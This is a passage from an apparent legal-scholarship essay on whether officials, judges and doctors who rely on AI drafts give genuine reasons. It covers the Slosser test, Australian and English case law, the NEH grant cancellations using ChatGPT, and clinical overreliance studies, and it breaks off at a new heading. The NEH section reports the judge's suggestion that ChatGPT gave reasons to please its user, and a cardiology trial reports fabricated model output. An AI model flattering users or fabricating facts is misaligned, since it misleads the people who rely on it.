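If the law judges an official by the written reasons, it may seem fair to judge an AI system in the same way. Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, defends this view, which he developed with colleagues, and argues that AI-supported decisions should meet the existing standard for human reasons, "no more, no less". An official who refuses a permit doesn't have to describe what happened in her brain, so Slosser sees no need for her to describe the mathematics of a system that helped her. The applicant needs to know the legal basis for the refusal, in terms useful for an appeal or a new application.

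Danish law, for example, compensates some parents who stay at home to care for a seriously ill child. A parent whose claim fails needs to know which part of the legal definition the child's illness did not meet, and why. A list of a computer model's numerical weights would not provide that explanation.

To check whether a system meets the standard, Slosser and his colleagues adapted Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Their administrative version has four steps:

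1. A human caseworker and the AI system each draft a decision on the same case.
2. A senior official receives both drafts without knowing who or what wrote them.
3. She finalizes the decision, working from the draft that is more convincing and explains the result better to the citizen.
4. The final decision joins the data from which the system learns.

The test would expose a system whose drafts leave out the legal basis, contradict themselves or ignore the facts of the case. Cruz signs because the system is usually right, and the test would also prevent this kind of reliance because she wouldn't know which draft was the system's. When the drafts reach different results, the senior official has a good reason to open the file.

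The invented record of 1,000 claims used earlier gives a rough idea of how many of the system's errors this test could catch. The system was right on 920 of those claims and unaided referees on 840. If they make their mistakes independently, their drafts would reach different results on about 214 claims, including about 67 of the 80 that the system gets wrong. The test would miss the other 13 or so because the human draft would contain the same mistake. In practice it would probably miss more, since a system that learns from human decisions is likely to share some of their errors.

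Spotting a disagreement is also easier than resolving it. The human draft would be the wrong one in about 147 of the 214 cases. If the senior official chose by tossing a coin, the department would get about 880 claims right overall, fewer than if it had always followed the system. She would have to choose correctly in about 69% of the disagreements to match the system's 920. If she chose the better-written draft without checking the file, she might well get fewer right than that. She also could not use what she knew about the system's weak spots, such as claims that involve a phone call, because she would not know which draft to distrust.

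The test does even less to show whether the reasons are genuine. The senior official compares two explanations, but neither has to include what led its author to the conclusion. If both drafts recommend denial, she can sign either one unread. And if she prefers a draft for its clear prose, the facts in it are not her reasons for the decision. When Slosser wrote in April 2022, it was hard for software to match a caseworker's draft. Language models now write so fluently that passing such a test is much weaker evidence that anyone has checked the facts.

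Slosser acknowledges several limits. He thinks the model suits only a few kinds of decisions, such as those on benefit applications and consumer complaints, where officials handle many similar cases on paper. Citizens may not trust a standard explanation from a machine even if they would accept the same words from a person. If the explanations officials give now are too thin, holding AI to the same standard could make them harder to improve. Using the test in full would also save little time, because a person would still have to draft every decision.

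### Whether judges should disclose their use of AI

Judges also have to give reasons, and in Europe this duty is part of the right to a fair trial. A judge doesn't have to answer every point the parties raise, but must address the arguments that could decide the case. As with officials, the usual test is whether the written judgment addresses those arguments, and AI can help a judge write one that passes.

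Some legal scholars have therefore considered whether judges who use AI should have to disclose more. One version of the proposal would require judges to state whether they used a system, for which part of the work, how much of its output went into the judgment and what role it played in the result. A more demanding version would also require a technical explanation of how the system works.

An account of how a decision-maker used AI could be short. In 2023 a Colombian judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in a ruling about medical costs for an autistic child. This kind of disclosure lets the losing side see what the judge asked and check the answers for errors. Without it, they may have no reason to suspect that a passage came from a chatbot.

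EU law does not clearly require decision-makers to disclose that AI drafted their written reasons. The AI Act requires disclosure when someone publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. But it exempts text that a human has reviewed if a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. A judge who edits and signs an AI draft could probably rely on that exemption, though it is unclear how thorough the review has to be.

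The technical form of the proposal has serious drawbacks. Most judges couldn't explain how a language model works, and the developer may keep the details secret. Even an accurate description would rarely help a tenant understand why she lost her home. It could also lead the parties into expensive arguments that have no bearing on the case.

Practical disclosure is less burdensome but has its own problems. If judges had to report every use of AI, including spelling corrections, the notices might soon become standard paragraphs that nobody reads. If the duty covered only important uses, each judge would have to decide which uses were important. Some might keep quiet about using AI to avoid an appeal, and suspicion would then fall mostly on the judges who were most open about it.

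In the experiments on memory and advice, people often forgot which ideas had come from a chatbot and underestimated how much its advice had influenced them. A judge can report fairly reliably that she asked a system to summarize the evidence, especially if the system keeps a log. Her statement that the summary did not affect her conclusion is less reliable, even if she is sincere. A disclosure rule would therefore work better if it required judges to report how they used the system, but not how much it influenced them.

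### What a well-written decision proves

The law's focus on written reasons is most useful when the reasons themselves are faulty. The plaintiffs in Hennepin County could look up the seven articles without knowing who had written the notices or why. A claimant can point out that a warning letter is not in the file, that the decision doesn't mention his main argument, or that the facts listed don't amount to misconduct. But someone still has to check the reasons, and a claimant without a lawyer may not know that a cited case doesn't exist.

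Doyle's decision has none of these faults. A court normally asks whether the explanation is adequate. If it is, the court has no grounds to send the case back just because Baker would have taken more care.

This gap existed before AI, but it mattered less because officials usually had to read the file to write a convincing explanation. Suppose that 80% of officials read the file, and that 90% of readers and 10% of non-readers produce a convincing statement of reasons. Out of every 100 officials, 72 would produce a convincing statement after reading the file, and 2 would produce one without reading it. About 97% of convincing statements would therefore come from officials who had read the file.

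Suppose that an AI tool lets the non-readers produce convincing statements 90% of the time as well. They then account for 18 convincing statements instead of 2, and the 97% falls to 80%. That is the same as the share of all officials who read the file, so the quality of a statement is no longer evidence of whether its author did. These figures are invented, and real tools may leave clues in the text. But as AI drafts improve, a claimant who suspects that nobody considered his phone call will increasingly need evidence from outside the decision, such as a log showing that the referee signed forty seconds after the draft arrived.

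## Legal duties that test whether the official thought about the case

A log of when a referee signed is of little use to a court that looks only at her written reasons. It matters much more where the law also requires *active consideration*, which means that decision-makers must think about the material themselves. A court applying that requirement examines who made the decision and what that person did first, so Doyle could lose even though every fact in her written reasons is true.

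### A summary is not enough

Australian courts have applied this requirement strictly. In the early 1990s, developers planned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. A group of Ngarrindjeri women objected that the area was sacred, for reasons their tradition did not allow men to learn. They set out those reasons in sealed envelopes that only women were to read. The minister for Aboriginal affairs, Robert Tickner, banned the bridge for 25 years under a statute that required him to consider the representations people had made. He left the envelopes for a female member of his staff to read.

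In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court of Australia ruled that the minister had not considered the women's representations because he had not read them, so the ban, which had been in the women's favour, was set aside. In the passages that Pasquale quotes, Justice Burchett said a minister may have help finding out what the material contains but cannot "simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others". Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary is considering someone else's view of the representations.

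Burchett's distinction is useful for AI tools. Software that finds every mention of a phone call in a transcript helps the referee learn what the material contains. But an AI draft that describes the worker's account of the call as unconvincing contains an assessment of its worth, which the referee would have to make again for herself. The distinction is less clear for a plain summary, because leaving a point out is also a judgment about its importance.

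Requiring a minister to read everything would be unreasonable. *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017) involved more than 700 pages of material, and Pasquale thinks insisting on every page would be too controlling. He would require the minister to consider the core arguments and any supporting points that could decide the case. But a minister who sees only a summary can't know whether it includes all of these, so she would at least need to read the affected person's own submission.

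In Carrascalao, a minister had personally cancelled two men's visas. The evidence showed that he had spent at most 43 minutes on the two cases combined, so he would have had to read more than 16 pages a minute to get through all the material. The court concluded that he could not have given the cases the thought the law required, so it set both decisions aside. Australia's High Court has since said that a decision-maker in this position must read, identify, understand and evaluate the representations, but it has warned judges against using the duty to second-guess the result.

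### A letter that nobody decided to send

A requirement of human thought can also work against the person affected. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich that he could settle his debt, including interest, if he paid about A$839,000 by a certain date. An officer had entered information into a template, and a computer had generated the letter. Pintarich paid, and the office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he owed more interest.

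In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges sided with the tax office, holding that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. No official had decided to waive the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the law should take account of how agencies now work, and that people should be able to treat an official letter as what it appears to be.

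Kerr's worry is serious for automated government. If a decision requires a human mental process, an agency can send a citizen a favourable computer-generated letter and then disown it by showing that nobody thought about it. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. Doyle's denial would probably count as a decision even under the majority's test, because she meant to deny the claim when she signed. The worker would complain that she made the decision without considering his case.

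### Discretion that an official has to use

English law has a similar requirement, the rule against *fettering discretion*. An official with a power to choose may follow a policy, but must remain willing to depart from it. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the ministry refused a company an investment grant for gas cylinders because its policy excluded items costing under £25. The company had spent about £4 million on the cylinders, which cost roughly £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because the ministry had been prepared to listen to arguments for an exception.

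A related rule forbids officials from handing a decision to someone else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister's policy was to refuse permission to dig gravel on certain farmland unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. A court quashed a refusal made under this policy because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, applied these rules to automated systems in *AI and Public Law*, a talk to government lawyers. He pointed out that courts have long let officials take advice, provided the adviser does not dictate the result. He thought an official could lawfully use an automated system if she could show that her oversight was more than token, that she had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that she had considered all the relevant data.

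Baker could show all three, and Cruz and Doyle would both fail on the first and third. But Cruz has admitted in writing that she followed the system, while a claimant would have to prove that Doyle did. The rule therefore puts candid officials at more risk than evasive ones, unless courts can find out what happened by other means.

Sales also saw a case for following a system closely. English courts increasingly accept that applying a policy consistently makes government fairer and more predictable, and software can do this more evenly than hundreds of officials can. He thought following a system closely was less suitable where the law calls for an evaluation, such as whether someone is "of good character", or where a person raises a relevant circumstance that the system was not trained to handle. The warehouse worker's phone call could be such a circumstance.

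Using software can also raise the more basic question of whether the law allows a machine to exercise an official's power. Under the *Carltona* doctrine, named after a 1943 case, civil servants can usually exercise powers that Parliament has given to their minister. Sales warned against assuming that this extends to machines. He expected little difficulty where an official actively decides with a system's help, but more where she only supervises the system and takes no part in individual cases.

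### Why American courts rarely question officials

The United States has a rule much like the Australian one, but its courts seldom enforce it. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, capped the fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court agreed that this, if true, would make the order invalid, because "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but the decision-maker had to consider it.

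When the case went back for trial, Wallace testified that he had read parts of the bulky record to get its general sense and had read the written arguments. The Supreme Court struck down the order in 1938 for a different reason: the agents had not had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's claims. Lawyers later questioned Wallace again, at length, about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In 1941 the Court said he should never have been questioned this way. Justice Frankfurter wrote that courts do not examine judges about how they reach their decisions and owe officials the same respect.

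Where an agency has made formal findings, a court can still question officials if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Otherwise judges presume that officials did their job. A claimant who suspects that Doyle signed without reading would need good evidence before a federal court would let his lawyer question her about it.

There are sensible reasons for this restraint. Senior officials would have little time to govern if every losing party could question them under oath. The experiments on choice and memory also suggest that even sincere testimony about past thoughts can be unreliable.

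### Contrived reasons

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court examined whether an official's stated reason was his real one. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that Justice Department officials made the request only after Ross's staff approached them.

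The Supreme Court held that the law allowed such a question and that the evidence before Ross could support asking it. It still refused to let the decision stand because the voting-rights explanation seemed "contrived". That explanation might have been sufficient if it had appeared to be Ross's real reason.

This is the closest American administrative law comes to requiring genuine reasons, but it applies to only some false reasons. Ross's stated reason was apparently a pretext. The Court also accepted that an official may have unstated motives alongside a genuine stated reason. Someone who confabulates hasn't planned an excuse, so there are no emails planning it, and Doyle's file might contain only a draft and a signature.

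### The humanities grants

The most detailed public record of officials using a chatbot to justify decisions comes from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds scholarship in fields such as history and literature. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful.

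Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the review. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in 2025 to cut spending, and neither had experience with grants or with judging humanities projects. NEH staff had already rated grants by their connection to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and similar themes. Fox took the grants they had marked as not applicable and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT with one question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters.

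Fox did not define DEI for the chatbot and did not know how it interpreted the term. Cavanaugh testified that the two men read only the descriptions in a spreadsheet, not the applications or supporting documents. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes, and its explanation only restated the project. It also answered yes for a study of ancient Jewish writings attributed to Moses and for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust.

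McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but nothing in her account of the record confirms it. The wording of the question may explain the answers just as well, since it asked whether a project related "at all" to diversity, and almost any project about people does.

The grant holders never received these explanations. The letters they received stated that the grants no longer served the agency's priorities, that the grants materially failed to comply with their terms, and that the NEH was redirecting money to further the President's agenda. The second reason was unsupported, because DOGE had made no findings about whether any grant holder had broken the terms.

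It is harder to tell how much the ChatGPT answers affected the cancellations. About 1,477 grants were on the lists for cancellation and only about 40 from the Biden years survived, so roughly 97% were cancelled. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was to "start afresh". He also complained at the time that some projects were on the list even though their own "DEI rationale" showed no connection to DEI. The answer cannot have been the reason for cancelling those projects, but a "yes" may have put some of the grants that NEH staff had cleared on the list.

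The statute gave the chairman the power to make these grants. The letters carried McDonald's name, but DOGE staff drafted them, typed in his signature and sent them from an address outside the agency. McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked Fox to spare some projects, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald later testified that he had made the final decisions, but he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not. McMahon called his signature a "fig leaf" and took his inability to explain the choices as a sign that he had not really made them.

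That signature can still mislead people. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, reports that McDonald cancelled the grants based on information from subordinates. But the judge found that he had not made the decision and that the people who had were not his subordinates.

The government also argued that if anyone had classified projects by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT and not the government. McMahon rejected this argument. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, and said the government had made the classifications "using ChatGPT". Fox had chosen the tool, written the question and acted on the answers. If the court had accepted the government's argument, any agency could avoid responsibility for discrimination by having software do the sorting.

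McMahon found that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants, that the government had punished people for their viewpoints, and that it had denied them equal protection under the Fifth Amendment. On equal protection, Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* quotes her as saying that the executive may not make race, ethnicity, national origin, religion or sex "the determinative factor" in such decisions. Her ruling did not rest on a duty to give reasons. She left the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act undecided, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear them. The *State Farm* test and much of the law on explanations are based on that Act, so the case doesn't establish that a one-line chatbot rationale is an inadequate reason.

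It would also do little to help the warehouse worker, because Nevada law gives the decision to the referee, and Doyle signs for herself. If McDonald had held the real power and accepted Fox's list without reading it, the finding about authority would have been much harder to reach, although the constitutional claims would have remained.

According to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*, the court permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations and ordered it to withdraw the letters. The ruling may not be final. The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reported in May 2026 that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still listed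 the litigation as ongoing in late August.

### Judges who copy and judges who use chatbots

Judges faced questions about copied reasoning before chatbots existed, because some judges adopt text written by the lawyers in their cases. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a woman claimed that a North Carolina town had refused to make her its recreation director because of her sex. The trial judge decided in her favour, asked her lawyer to draft the findings, and adopted much of the draft. The US Supreme Court criticized the practice but treated the findings as the judge's own, because he had given the town a chance to respond to the draft and his final version differed from it.

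Canada's Supreme Court went further in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a case about a baby who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge had copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the family's lawyers. The Court presumed that he had still done his job. Copying alone would justify overturning a judgment only if it would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the issues. This judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, which suggested that he had considered the issues himself.

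England's Court of Appeal estimated in *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013) that 94% of the words in a judgment about spread-betting debts came from the winning side's lawyer. The document's properties listed the lawyer as its author. The appeal judges strongly disapproved of the copying, but they let the result stand because the trial judge had added enough of his own to show that he had considered the losing side's case.

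All three courts looked for signs of independent thought in what the judge had changed, added or rejected. Those signs are harder to detect when the text comes from a chatbot, because the parties can compare a copied judgment with the lawyer's submission but normally have no copy of the chatbot's draft. The losing side has also had a chance to answer the other lawyer's arguments, but may never have seen the chatbot's. However, copying from a chatbot doesn't create the same appearance of favouring one party, because the chatbot doesn't represent either side.

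The Colombian judge who printed his exchange with ChatGPT made the comparison much easier. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed his ruling in judgment T-323 of 2024 and found no breach of the right to a fair trial. It accepted that he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot, so the chatbot had not replaced his reasoning. On the Court's account, he was in Adler's position. The Court also said that judges who use such tools must be open about it and check the output, and it told the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidance.

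The criminal appeals court in Esquel, in Argentina's Chubut province, reached the opposite result in October 2025. It annulled a man's robbery conviction and ordered a new trial before another judge. The original judgment still contained a chatbot's message offering a re-edited section, ready to copy and paste. With no record of what the trial judge had asked the chatbot, the appeals court could not establish how much of the reasoning was his.

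The message was consistent with the judge having decided the case himself and used the chatbot only to tidy his prose. Under the Canadian approach, the convicted man might have had to show that this wasn't what happened. The Argentine court instead counted the missing record against the judge, which seems fairer in a criminal case because only the judge could have kept one.

Other mistakes are discovered because the text is wrong. Pasquale cites two American federal judges who withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with generative AI. The orders misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

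### Whether thinking can be delegated

Pasquale argues that an official cannot delegate the duty to think about a case. Defenders of AI drafts often compare them to a law clerk's memo, and he has two replies. First, a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, while a language model predicts the next piece of text. Second, even a perfect clerk could not consider the case on the minister's behalf. He also stresses Justice Kiefel's remark that a minister must appreciate who is making an argument, and he thinks a machine could only simulate that appreciation.

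The second reply is stronger than the first. If Baker checks a draft's grounds and decides on them, it doesn't matter much whether the draft's author had any experience of life. She breaches the duty if she checks nothing, even when a thoughtful clerk wrote the memo. A machine's lack of experience matters most when nobody else has thought about the case either.

Samaha's defence of some rubber-stamping starts from officials' limited time. The duty to think about a case can be very demanding. Sales quotes a British government claim that a typical housing development application produces 4,000 pages of documents. Pasquale would handle such volumes by appointing more ministers or having Parliament spread the duty among more people. Officials would still think about each case, but this would cost money, and applicants would wait longer until the new people were in place.

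The NEH illustrates Samaha's point. Before 2025, its chairs accepted the expert council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trusted the review process. Peer reviewers had read each proposal, staff had made recommendations, and the council had considered them. A chair who signed after a quick look was relying on people who had studied the application and had a recognized role in judging it. DOGE's list also went to the chair's office in 2025, but the people who compiled it had not read the applications.

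Approving a decision without examining it is therefore much easier to defend if someone earlier in the process thought about the case. In Nevada's appeals, nobody does if the referee relies on the AI's draft, because weighing the testimony is her job. Accuracy may make up for this lack of thought in a routine calculation. But Pasquale has the better argument where the law names a person to resolve disputed facts, because the legislature could have asked for an accurate prediction if that was all it wanted.

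### Proving that nobody thought

Even a clear duty to think is hard to enforce. Samaha, quoted by Pasquale, notes that rubber-stamping is difficult to define and to verify, and that the people who could set up checks are often not the ones asking for them. An official can read every page without paying attention, or grasp the decisive point in two minutes because she has seen many similar cases.

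Timing is the simplest evidence, but it is better at showing that a referee did not consider a case than that the referee did. A referee who had the file open for forty seconds did not have time to compare the draft with a long transcript. A longer time, such as forty minutes, shows only that the file was open, and a referee who knows that the time is logged could leave it open while doing something else.

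Patterns across many cases can reveal more. Suppose a referee signs 400 drafts in a year without changing the result in any of them, and the system is right 92% of the time. About 32 of those drafts would have been wrong. If she checked well enough to catch even half of the errors, the chance of her finding none would be less than one in a million, so her record would be strong evidence that she does not check.

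It would still not show that she failed to check this worker's claim, and Sales notes that administrative law mostly deals with one person's case at a time. English courts also rarely hear live witnesses in such cases or order the government to hand over documents. They rely on a *duty of candour*, which requires public bodies to explain the relevant facts and their reasoning, even when this hurts their defence. When someone wants to challenge an automated decision, Sales would apply the duty before a claim begins, because otherwise the person may not learn enough to bring one.

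He also suggested that if there are signs of a wider problem with a system, courts could require the authority to explain how the system works and what results it produces. Judges already draw conclusions against a party who could call an informative witness but doesn't. They could do the same with a department that has signing times and earlier drafts but won't produce them. This would be fairer than expecting the worker to prove what Doyle was thinking.

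The humanities case shows how much can depend on getting the documents. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record. None mentioned ChatGPT, keyword searches or DOGE's part in choosing the grants. McMahon relied on the census case to order a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. The grant holders' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. The plaintiffs sued in May 2025 but did not get the search order until December. They included national associations with experienced lawyers, and few people appealing a denial of unemployment benefits will have that kind of help.

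## Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who follow AI advice

An unemployment referee makes a decision that binds the worker, whereas a doctor or lawyer more often gives advice and the patient or client decides what to do with it. The patient or client needs the adviser's reasons in order to choose, and a court may also check those reasons later. Professional rules therefore require the adviser not only to reach a defensible result but also to exercise independent judgment and explain the advice in a way the patient or client can use.

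### What a patient needs to know

Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth at a Scottish hospital in 1999. According to Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, her doctor did not tell her about a 9–10% risk of a serious complication. Most women who were told of the risk chose a caesarean, and the doctor thought this was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders became stuck during the birth, and he was left severely disabled. Seven UK Supreme Court judges decided in the mother's favour (*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, 2015).

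The test from the Montgomery case, quoted in *Change in Doctors' Information Obligations*, requires a doctor to take reasonable care to ensure that the patient knows of any material risks in the recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Montgomery's doctor had a reason for her advice, and some colleagues would have defended it, but she failed in her duty because she withheld information the patient needed to make the choice herself.

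The same court limited the duty in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). It held that a doctor uses professional judgment to decide which alternatives are reasonable, and is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would support her view. An AI model could easily take over this step. If it lists two of five possible treatments and the doctor discusses only those two, the patient never hears about the other three. A court would ask whether responsible doctors could have left out the same three, so a doctor who never considered them might still win.

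### A recommendation the doctor cannot explain

In an invented consultation, Mr Novak, a 64-year-old bus driver, has early prostate cancer. His hospital's AI model has processed his scans and records and recommended surgery. The reasonable alternatives are radiotherapy and regular monitoring. Surgery more often leaves men leaking urine, while radiotherapy more often causes bowel problems. His doctor, Evans, has no strong view and can't say why the model recommended surgery. She knows that in testing the model chose the same treatment as a panel of specialists in 910 of 1,000 cases.

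She could give Novak that figure, but it would cover only a small part of what he needs:

| What Novak needs to know | What the 91% figure tells him |
|---|---|
| Whether the recommendation is likely to be sound | Something, if the test included men like him, but it measures agreement with specialists and not how patients fared |
| What could go wrong with surgery | Nothing |
| What the alternatives are and what risks they carry | Nothing |
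| Why surgery suits him better than radiotherapy | Only that specialists would probably have chosen it too |
| What would make surgery the wrong choice | Nothing |

Evans can explain the risks and the alternatives from published trials and her hospital's own results, without knowing how the model works. An unexplained recommendation therefore doesn't prevent Novak from giving valid consent. The last two rows are harder. If he tells her that he dreads leaking urine during a four-hour shift, she can't tell whether the model took this into account. It probably didn't, since his records are unlikely to mention it. But she can weigh it herself, and might then recommend radiotherapy or tell him that the treatments are close enough for his own preference to decide.

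She could also tell him that she is relying on the program, that it usually agrees with specialists, and that she doesn't know why it recommends surgery here. This is more useful to Novak than Cruz's similar statement was to the warehouse worker, because Novak has not yet lost anything. He can give the recommendation little weight, ask for a second opinion or follow it. Evans should not make up a clinical reason, such as the position of the tumour, because Novak might choose surgery believing that she had reached that view herself.

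It is less clear whether Evans has to mention the model at all. The Montgomery test covers risks and alternatives, and software that suggests a treatment is neither. But the suggestion could be wrong, which is a risk of acting on it, and some patients would attach significance to that risk. No British court appears to have decided the point. If Evans is relying mainly on the model when she recommends surgery, she has a good reason to mention it even if the law does not require it, because "I recommend surgery" would otherwise imply a judgment she did not make.

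### What medical regulators expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. In May 2024 it published recommendations on AI in clinical care, which its delegates then adopted (Medical Board of California, 2026). The federation holds that doctors who use AI remain responsible for the care they give and must apply their own judgment to its output. The recommendations guide state boards but do not themselves bind doctors.

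California has gone further with a statute, AB 1979, though its final wording is weaker than that of an earlier draft. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version, sponsored by the state's nurses' association, would have required hospitals and clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of a decision-support system, and that a licensed professional *exercised* independent judgment when approving a decision based on one. The version the governor signed on 30 September requires providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional *retains the ability* to exercise independent judgment, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

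A doctor who may override the model still has the ability to do so even if she never opens the chart, so a hospital doctor in Doyle's position could sign all day without putting her employer in breach. The softer wording is easier to defend as a rule for employers, because a hospital can't inspect its doctors' thoughts but can control how many cases they get and what happens to those who disagree with the software. If it allows a minute per patient or penalizes overrides, it arguably takes the ability away. According to a CalMatters summary of the bill, clinics also may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, and the medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who break these rules.

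A second bill, AB 2575, addressed what clinicians know about the software. According to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), the April version would require that anyone using a decision-support system receive information about it, including a notice that they may override it when their judgment calls for that.

### Clinicians who receive right and wrong advice

These rules rely on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. In the best-known early test, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, or 4 if a heat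 map showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11 points. Heat maps for that model should have warned the clinicians, because they highlighted irrelevant areas, but accuracy still fell by 9 points. The difference between 11 and 9 was small enough to be due to chance.

Another study suggests that experience only partly protects professionals against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

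| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of each gap may exist because the right suggestions helped readers. Clinics would also soon stop using a real product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms. Even so, very experienced readers got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

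Language models give reasons in words, which might be easier to check than a heat map, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, found that suggested diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but made no difference to specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and having the model reason at greater length did not restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that explanations do not reliably reduce overreliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer more when advice is harder to verify.

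That last point may explain a more encouraging result from *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomized trial published in 2026, in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They usually caught these, and they made fewer errors when working with the model. But many of the fabrications were easy to check. In one, the model reported a feature of the heart muscle that the patient's MRI results did not mention. A cardiologist can check such a claim against the results in seconds, whereas a radiologist who doubts a suggested mammogram rating can only compare it with her own reading of the same image.

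Doctors can also lose accuracy by trusting themselves too much. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians chose treatments for hard cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician saw AI advice on all but one case, and in the cases without advice they made the best choice only 47.1% of the time (106 of 225 decisions). If a model does better than that, a rule that encourages doctors to override it could harm patients.

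*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have dismissed good advice, while others may not have known how to use the tool.

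Markers in that trial gave credit for the diagnosis, the next steps, and the evidence that the physician listed for and against each possibility. They judged the quality of this evidence only as written, so a physician who copied the model's list would have scored as well as one who had found the same evidence in the case.

Other studies measure how far advice moves people. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists several that use a figure called *weight of advice*:

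(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 45%. Her weight of advice is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75, meaning she moved three quarters of the way towards the AI's estimate. If her notes attribute the 45% entirely to a blood test she had already seen when she wrote 30%, they leave out most of what changed her mind. None of these trials appears to have compared clinicians' stated reasons with their weight of advice.

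The formula also requires an estimate made before the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors received suggestions while they were still questioning the patient, and the researchers reported a sign of overreliance. A doctor who works this way may never form a first view that she or anyone else could use to measure the AI's influence.

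### Lawyers who advise and lawyers who argue

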